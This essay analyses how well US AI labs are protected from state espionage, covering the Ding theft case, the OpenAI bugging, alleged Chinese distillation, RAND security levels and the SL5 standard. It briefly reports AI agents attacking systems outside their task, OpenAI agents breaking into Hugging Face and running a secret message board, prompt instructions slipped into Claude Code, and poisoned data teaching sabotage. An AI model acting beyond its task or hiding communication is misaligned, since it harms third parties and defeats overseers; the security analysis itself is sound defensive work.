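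Anthropic has since spent some of its time on safety. On 30 November it delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and Amodei said he might wait longer if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of four to nine months, between a sixth and a third. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, and a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so such a delay mostly gives up sales. It also keeps a valuable model that spies might want on the company's computers for longer, though competitors can't distil the model before its release.

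Some precautions don't require a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures are too small a burden to change who wins. If so, labs can adopt them today, with or without better protection from spies. A lead matters for more burdensome precautions, such as holding back a finished automated researcher for several months, and there is little evidence that labs would use a lead this way.

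### Secure first, then advance

Aschenbrenner wants the labs to tighten security while they race. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Harjas (2026) starts from much the same facts but argues that the labs should not push the frontier at all until they can resist a state, because a theft would leave them with no lead to spend on alignment. He points out that a small security company, Hacktron, took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, and infers that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. The hijacked accounts don't prove that anyone could have taken the weights, but they give little reason to think OpenAI is ready for a determined intelligence service.

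One clear advantage of Harjas's order is that the slow part comes first, so nobody has to trust a lab to slow down later. The delay would also give alignment researchers time, whatever the labs planned to do with their lead.

The effect of pausing American AI development until the labs are secure depends on what rivals do meanwhile. SL5 protections are unlikely to be ready before 2028, at least a year away. If American labs paused for a year and Chinese labs didn't, a lead of four to nine months would be gone without any theft. Chinese labs might slow down too, since they learn partly from American models, but probably not enough to preserve the American lead. Experts also disagree about whether any system can resist a top-priority state operation, so the pause could last indefinitely.

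A narrower version seems more sensible. Labs could keep improving and selling ordinary products but hold off on training an automated AI researcher until they reached a set security level, perhaps SL4 to begin with. They would give up less of their lead and still avoid building the system most worth stealing before they could protect it. But a lab that made this promise without the others would face the same pressure that Anthropic faced in February.

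### Rules that would turn a lead into time

Amodei wants the government to remove some of that pressure. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the labs must slow down. He was convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. Companies can't arrange all of this among themselves, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

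His November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI with little human control), and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The last two would create the time. The evaluators would work inside the labs, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees, and would check that the labs slowed down. Anthropic has already begun to work with such evaluators, and Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September plan.

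So far the companies have mostly made promises. In September, six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic's safety roadmap also includes a goal to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company takes such goals seriously enough to have finished one, on testing its own safeguards, three months early. But *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) lists goals the company has either completed or "meaningfully modified", and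 since Anthropic can modify its goals, it could also drop them when a competitor gets close.

Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and the policies it asks for deserve scrutiny. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wasn't sure it was better than no bill.

To make the premise true, a law would have to bind every American frontier lab and take effect when outside evaluators, rather than the companies, found that a model had reached a certain level of ability. In the earlier example, the leader could stop for only one month before the next American lab passed it. If both had to stop at the same point, they could stop for up to seven months, minus any time lost to the security measures, and neither would lose customers to the other by obeying.

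Someone would still have to estimate how far behind the foreign rival was. If regulators overestimated the gap, the rival would pass the American labs during the pause. If they announced the pause when the rival was close, it would know to hurry, which is the danger Emery-Xu and his co-authors found in decisive races. Regulators could reduce both risks by using only part of the estimated lead, say four months of seven, and by having the evaluators report to them in private.

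## What have states taken from AI labs so far?

The 60% chance of theft in the earlier calculation was an assumption, and the public record has few cases to check it against. Only one has gone through a full trial. The judge upheld the verdict that an engineer had stolen AI secrets, but found too little proof that he had meant to help a state.

### The engineer who copied Google's documents

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He began copying confidential documents three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card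 for fast connections between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Ding took plans for the computing system that trains the models, not model weights or training methods. The plans might help a country that is short of computing power, though someone would still have to manufacture the chips.

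By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive while still employed by Google. To raise money, he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads, he downloaded the files to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier ruled, Courthouse News reported, that a government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, so prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing knew of Ding.

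In June, Judge Chhabria upheld the theft verdict against former Google engineer Ding, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was forming, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August, Chhabria threw out all seven economic espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

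The prosecutors did have some evidence of a link to the state. Ding had applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to attract skilled people, and had written that he would help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. But this shows only what Ding was offering, and an ambitious founder might say the same to win a grant. The US government still treats the case as a matter between states. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against the theft conviction.

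### Two breaches at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they told neither the public nor the FBI. Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government out. The breach supports his complaint about weak security, but nobody has shown that China was behind it.

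The second case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, and he had no permission to attend meetings there. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

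OpenAI thinks someone installed the recorder on about 28 September, which would mean staff found it within days. But prosecutors say Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, made throughout September. If so, he had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

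Suspicion has fallen on Saudi Arabia, which isn't among the countries that Aschenbrenner warns about most. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that in October a judge ordered him held as a flight risk. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, Alfozan had allegedly planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on one-way tickets three days after the day he was arrested. Prosecutors say the Saudi government booked the flights. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles later offered to pay his bail, however high, which the judge compared to a blank cheque.

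These are odd things for a government to do for an ordinary engineer, but they don't prove spying. Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, and the charge doesn't identify who would have received them. Recordings of such meetings would be valuable to a competitor or an investor as well as to a state. On 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia, according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes CNBC. The prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

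### What the US agencies say about distillation

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes a much larger loss, though no court has tested its claims. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

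American labs don't offer their services in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through intermediaries. Some of these were grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass on customers' requests and hide where they came from. Other requests went through cloud providers and services that offer many companies' models in one place. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. If a lab blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. MiniMax also allegedly slipped instructions into its requests to make Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

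The agencies list dozens of models and the skills each company sought, which suggests they have detailed information. But they publish no logs, account records or model comparisons, and some of the details are inconsistent. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 using American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. The agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

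The advisory is a poor guide to how much each company took. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software, which may have broken Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation. These problems don't make the main accusation false, and the Reuters review of Chinese documents and Anthropic's own complaints support it.

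The Chinese state's role is even less certain. The agencies think the government was "likely" aware, and US intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. Even if the government knew about the distilling, it may not have ordered it. On this evidence, companies did it for commercial reasons and Beijing probably let them.

DeepSeek has disputed the charge of copying in the past. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its training data contained some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't rule out copying, but thought that other groups' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed to copy. That exchange took place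 a year before the advisory and covers only one model.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Billions of tokens is a small amount by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. Ten billion tokens of American answers would be less than 0.1% of that. Distillation therefore can't have supplied most of the text these models learned from, and the companies still had to train large models themselves.

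But a small amount of the right data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code or use tools. Early research cast doubt on this. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the models' answers highly, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

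Distillation works better when the teacher's answers include its reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions written by R1. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error, without a teacher. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had full access to the reasoning. American labs usually hide most of a model's reasoning from customers, partly to prevent this kind of copying, but the agencies say the Chinese companies have found ways to extract it.

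The timing of one alleged case also gives an idea of what distillation can do. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot had less than two months to collect and use the data, which is enough time to refine a nearly finished model but not to build one.

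Distillation probably saves Chinese labs months of work on particular skills, and they can repeat it each time an American lab releases a better model, but it doesn't give them the original model. Even a very good distilled model is usually weaker than the original outside the material it was trained on, which may be why Kimi K3 did so well at building websites and so badly at hacking.

### An insider's 90%

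People who have worked inside the labs suspect there has been more spying. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, said he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. He also argued that China can hack American AI companies and steal their technology.

That is a reason to expect spies, but it isn't evidence of any. Coxon trained models, and a researcher has no special knowledge of what the company's security team or the FBI knows. He would know how easily a colleague could steal something, which is useful but doesn't show whether anyone has.

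His number is less extreme than it sounds, because a single spy would make it true. Suppose each of *n* employees independently has the same small chance *q* of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 10,000 employees, it reaches 90% when *q* is about 1 in 4,300. Someone could believe that nearly every employee is loyal and still agree with Coxon about the companies taken together. But a spy may have no access to anything important, so even if the 90% is correct, it is little evidence of what China has obtained.

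### No known theft of weights

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's weights. Weights have leaked without espionage, however. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week.

A state could steal a model without the public finding out. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for over a year about a lesser breach. A government that learns of a theft through its own spies may also keep quiet to protect those spies. The state that stole the model can run it privately, where outsiders won't recognize it. RAND's experts also thought that most top-level state attacks stay hidden.

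Suppose that someone puts the chance of a past theft at 30%, and thinks that such a theft would stay secret 80% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%.

If they thought only half of such thefts would stay secret, their estimate should fall to 18%. In both cases, silence is only weak evidence against theft, and the final estimate depends mostly on the initial one.

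There are some reasons to take the lack of public reports of stolen weights a little more seriously. The US government has been eager to publicize cases that embarrass China or show its own vigilance. It prosecuted Ding for espionage on evidence that the judge found insufficient, and it publicly accused six companies by name. It would have strong reasons to reveal a theft of weights if it knew of one and could do so safely. Chinese companies also wouldn't need to work so hard at distilling American models if they could use the originals, although a government could keep stolen weights from its own companies.

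The known cases are also a biased sample, because clumsy thieves are easier to catch. Ding uploaded documents to an account in his own name, and whoever bugged OpenAI's conference room hid the recorder in toilet paper. A trained intelligence officer would probably hide the theft better.

### Different losses need different remedies

Each of these losses happened by a different route, and the main parts of the lock-down would have stopped only some of them.

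| How the information left | Would an air gap help? | Would vetting help? | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uploaded documents to a personal account | Yes, if the documents stayed on the isolated network | Not at hiring; later checks on outside jobs might | Alerts for bulk copying, and access only to what the job needs |
| Someone recorded meetings | No | Possibly | Searches for devices, and locked meeting rooms |
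| A hacker read an internal forum | Only if staff kept secrets off connected systems | No | Better protected accounts, and fewer secrets in company-wide discussions |
| Customers distilled a model | No | No | Checks on customers, and limits on suspicious use |

A careful company would already take the measures needed to prevent a theft like Ding's. He copied documents for about a year, and an alert for large uploads to private accounts might have stopped him in the first month. A background check in 2019 would have found nothing because, according to prosecutors, he began stealing three years later.

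Distillation is the larger problem for the lock-down. Even if a lab put its weights behind an air gap, gave every employee a security clearance and searched every room, its rivals could still use a reseller to get the model's outputs and train their own models on them.

The agencies instead advise labs to look for unusual customers. A new account that immediately uses as much as it can is suspicious, and so is a personal subscription with the traffic of a large business. The companies spread their requests over many providers, so each provider sees only a small part of the traffic, and labs and cloud companies would have to share what they find. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. That could work, but a lab that suspects the wrong customer would give an honest user worse answers without telling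 them.

None of these measures can stop distillation completely while a lab sells its model to the public. The resellers can open new accounts, and the lab loses more business the more tightly it restricts its customers.

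## What would keep model weights from a determined state?

When a lab sells its model's answers, rivals can inevitably learn something from them, but the lab never has to hand over the weights. It could in principle keep the weights in a single building, unlike ideas or answers. Most of the engineering work on lock-down focuses on the weights.

Someone who stole the weights would also get the model without the filters that ordinary customers face. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched for general use in June 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organizations could use. Fable 5 adds filters that block dangerous requests, and these run alongside the model and aren't in the weights file.

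### How RAND arrived at its levels

RAND based its security levels mostly on what experts told it. For the 2024 report, it first compiled a list of 38 ways to steal model weights. A method made the list if someone had demonstrably used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were still secret. The methods fall into nine groups, ranging from stolen passwords and tampered equipment to bribery and a military takeover of the building.

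The experts then scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. RAND showed them the draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. The published scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, so some scores probably rest on a few opinions. Finally, RAND described a benchmark for each level: a sample set of measures that should stop the matching class of attacker.

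Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more used to. Only six were government security specialists, who presumably know the most about what states can do and are the least free to discuss it. This is another reason to trust the lower levels more than the upper ones.

### What changes between SL3 and SL5

At SL3, a lab keeps its weights on a few closely monitored systems and limits direct access to a small group of people. Everyone else uses the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. The lab also watches for disloyal employees and pays outsiders to attack its defences. These measures are demanding, but most would be familiar to security staff at a large bank.

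The attacker SL5 is meant to stop has about 100 times as many people as a crime syndicate and 1,000 times as much money. The lab has to assume that this attacker knows of software flaws nobody else has found and may already have someone on the staff. Adding more of the same defenses doesn't help much against such an attacker. RAND proposes making the weights physically difficult to remove, with isolated networks for all work on them, a hard limit on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights.

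A lab can reach SL3 by tightening its existing security, but SL5 requires new buildings and chips that nobody sells yet.

### The SL5 design

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, a list of requirements for RAND's top security level. They assume an adversary at the top of RAND's scale, with expertise years ahead of public research. The draft covers only measures that a lab must begin years in advance, so a lab would also need many ordinary controls. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but that doesn't mean either company has agreed to follow the standard.

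The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several buildings, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, connected by encrypted links. The inner layer consists of "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one building. They hold the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them, so training, running the model and research on its inner workings all happen there.

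Computers in an enclave run only programs that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so any later change to a program would be detectable. Researchers can't try out new code there, so they do it in the outer network. AI models also write and run experiments in that network, in confined environments with few privileges. This division seems sensible because it keeps the least predictable code off the computers that hold the weights.

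This network is closed to the public, so a lab couldn't sell access to a model from inside it. To release the model, the lab would have to put a copy in an ordinary data centre, and spies would target that copy. RAND's 2024 report assumed that most models need to be online for customers, which rules out this much isolation. SL5 in this form therefore suits models that a lab keeps for itself or hasn't released yet.

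### How long would it take to copy the file?

The limit on outgoing data is the best idea in the standard. Hardware enforces it, so it holds even if intruders control the computers inside an enclave and nobody has noticed them. The time they need to get the file out is

*t* = 8*S* / *B*,

where *S* is the size of the file in bytes, *B* is the limit in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 100 kilobits per second, roughly twice the speed of an old dial-up modem, it takes 80 million seconds, or about 2.5 years.

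The limit on how fast the weights can be copied only has to make theft slower than a rival's own progress, not impossible. If Chinese labs are four to nine months behind, they would have built something better themselves long before the copy was complete, and would no longer want it.

But the lab's own work has to pass through the same narrow connection. Suppose each running copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token.

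| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Copies of the model whose full output fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 625 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | About 60 |

Sixty copies may be plenty for a small research group, but the standard is mainly for labs about to automate their research. Such a lab would want to run at least thousands of copies, and a connection slow enough to be safe couldn't carry the full output of all those copies.

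Thiergart and colleagues suggest some ways around this. The lab can move data-heavy work into the enclave so the data never has to leave. It can discard the model's reasoning and send out only its conclusions, which would allow ten times as many copies if reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output. It can also have the model write a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside carry it out. These look workable, though safety staff often read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and would have to do so inside the enclave.

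The limit also depends on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. Engineers routinely shrink models by storing their weights less precisely. At 100 kilobits per second, a copy a quarter of the size would take under eight months to steal, which is no longer comfortably slow. The draft gives no specific limits and leaves each lab to set its own based on the size of its model. According to the draft, the method fails if the model isn't much larger than the outputs the lab needs.

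### Guards, walls and chips

A slow connection doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. It may even mean more drives are in use, because anything too large for the connection has to move between enclaves on encrypted drives. Two-person rules are meant to address this risk. They require at least two authorized people to be present in the secure areas at all times and to escort everyone else. They also require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, so that no single employee can copy the file.

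As a made-up example of how much this helps, suppose that 50 people have this access and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5%, and the chance that at least two do is about 0.1%. In reality the second figure would be higher, since a spy can help recruit a colleague. But the spies would also have to be on duty together, and each would risk approaching the wrong person. Thiergart and colleagues also want strict background checks, and see the two-person rules partly as insurance because there are limits to what a private company can find out.

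The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms holding its most sensitive intelligence. Walls muffle speech, there are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. If OpenAI had held its executive meetings in such a room, hiding a recorder behind the television would have been much harder.

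Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals, from which a well-equipped state can extract information. The cabinets that hold machines in an enclave must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could use such signals to communicate in secret.

The hardest requirements to meet may be those for the chips. An AI chip normally sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, the host, which manages it. The SL5 design treats the host as untrusted. Data reaches the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before they reach the host. An intruder who has taken over the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. The chip must also reject any program without a valid signature and prove to other machines that the chip itself hasn't been altered.

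Current chips provide only some of these protections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the ordinary processor for some of them, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise that their products will resist an attacker with physical access. Designers have to build such features in before manufacturing starts, so labs need to ask for them years ahead.

Labs would also have to check that their chips and other parts are what they seem. They would test a sample of the AI chips before accepting a delivery, X-ray critical components, and keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do. Data on encrypted links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a hidden flaw in one wouldn't expose the data.

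### What the authors of the standard don't know

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their draft standard has gaps, including in its protection against harmful data. A lab has to keep bringing in text and code from outside, so a state that couldn't steal a model might still plant material that teaches it to sabotage research or leak secrets. Their standard requires labs to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it before it goes further, but they write that today's screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers, and they aren't sure that better methods will arrive.

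They also don't know whether any long-distance link is safe from a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Enclaves already can't connect directly to each other, which rules out the usual way of training one model at several sites. The only alternative they offer, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites on drives once a day. A lab whose power supply forces it to spread its training across sites could find this the most expensive rule to follow.

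The draft lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify its buildings, and it raises the question of whether this gives any real assurance compared with government inspection. It probably gives too little, because a lab that is afraid of falling behind has a strong incentive to approve its own buildings, and outsiders can't go inside to check.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten existing cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. That suggests the danger is to the older methods that computers use to agree on keys and check signatures. Signed programs and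 encrypted links are central to SL5, so a lab that builds to the standard should use the newer methods from the start. The discoveries also give spies another reason to steal from the labs.

### How secure are the labs today?

According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the security reviews. SL3 is meant to keep out criminals, not governments. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

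Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but in a risk report in August the company itself called its security insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released more than a year earlier. It said that sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer does better.

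That admission nearly settles the argument over SL3. Anthropic's policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop such an employee, so a company that doesn't claim to stop one isn't fully at SL3, whatever an inspection of its internal systems would show.

Anthropic has begun to implement some SL5 ideas. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold its weights, and that access to the weights required two people's approval. It called the rate limits preliminary and hasn't said how low they are.

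The other labs' promises have been weaker or vaguer. Nevo complains that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate, let alone a state. The same framework recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of an AI research team, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner fears. OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security for dangerous models but, in Nevo's reading, didn't commit the company to any concrete measures or benchmarks.

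### What the break-ins tell us

The security firm Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Companies run such programmes so that friendly hackers find flaws before hostile ones do, which is good practice and makes the break-in less alarming than it sounds. At SL3, an ordinary employee's account, like the two Hacktron took over, also shouldn't give anybody the weights.

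Even so, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes just three researchers in India, who had help from Claude. That help points to a weakness in RAND's scale, which measures attackers in people, months and dollars as of 2024. If an AI model can do much of the work, a small team moves up a class or two without hiring anyone, and a defence that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it. Defenders can use AI too, but Nevo expects them to adopt it more slowly because they have to test and approve a new tool before relying on it.

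Two other incidents are more worrying because outsiders noticed them first. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

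OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. According to tbreak's *OpenAI’s AI agents ran a secret message board for months*, OpenAI didn't link the break-in to its evaluation until Hugging Face found exposed credentials.

If the labs needed outsiders to tell them what contractors and misbehaving agents had done, they can't count on noticing an intelligence service, which is much more careful. This is the best argument for measures like the limit on outgoing data, which work whether or not anyone notices the intruder.

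The labs seem to be taking spies more seriously. They have begun to recruit from the intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

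### Why labs spend too little on security

Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies would need a law to make them guard their most valuable property. One is competition, the same tragedy of the commons that worries Aschenbrenner. The other is that most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, which economists call an externality. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in an American model for use in a future war, and the company's profits don't suffer until the war comes.

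A lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can go on selling access to the model. The thief can hardly offer the stolen model to the lab's American customers, and a year later it is out of date.

Suppose a theft would do $100 billion of damage, of which the lab would bear $10 billion, and a $3 billion security programme would lower the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The programme is worth 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion to the lab, so a purely self-interested lab won't pay for it. It is worth $20 billion to society as a whole. These figures are invented, but a similar gap exists whenever other people bear most of the harm.

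This would also explain why the labs have stopped at their current level of security. Criminals can extort money from a company, and a disgruntled employee can post its model online for anyone to use. Both hurt the company directly, so it has good commercial reasons to work towards SL3, but far fewer to go on to SL5. Labs do care about more than profit, and a theft would embarrass them in front of investors, but only if it became public.

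Nevo concludes that the government should lead the effort. He wants it to start with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones, and then build full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

An externality is a good reason for government action, but not necessarily for taxpayer funding. Governments usually make factories pay for their own pollution filters. Anthropic raised over $81 billion in a single share sale, so the leading labs can afford extensive security if the law requires it. A rule covering every American lab would also address the competitive pressure between them, though not the pressure from China.

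However, some of what labs need isn't for sale. Only the government and its contractors can get the best American encryption devices or use a programme of trusted chip factories. Rosen argues that labs would also benefit from classified assessments of the threats against them. The most reasonable division is for companies to pay for the buildings and the government to supply what only it has.

### The cost in speed, and the date

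Slower research may be a bigger drawback of strict security than the expense. Rosen says protection against states requires isolated networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, and Mehta notes that all of this could slow the development of models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was consciously slowing research to upgrade its security, according to tbreak, but it didn't say by how much. The amount matters because, in the earlier calculation, strict security was worth having with a four-month lead if it slowed research by 5%, but not if it slowed research by 10%.

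The parts of the SL5 package probably differ a lot in how much they slow people down. Shielded cabinets and better chips cost money, but a researcher would hardly notice them. Keeping fewer copies of the weights shouldn't slow people much either. An air gap would slow them more, because researchers and AI agents lose the internet and every new piece of software has to be screened. The ban on trying out code next to the weights would most hinder people who study the inside of models, including many who work on safety.

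The Task Force and Nevo both propose "optionality", which means preparing everything now but accepting the slowdown of a full lockdown only when a model is worth it. A lab with a finished secure building and the right chips could work normally until it was close to automating its research, and then move into the building. This avoids most of the early delay that made a full lockdown look like a bad choice for a country with a short lead.

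The plan may not be ready in time, though. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Allowing six months for the move, a lab that wanted full protection at the start of that year would have to give the order around July 2027, but the Task Force's own target for having the option ready is 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

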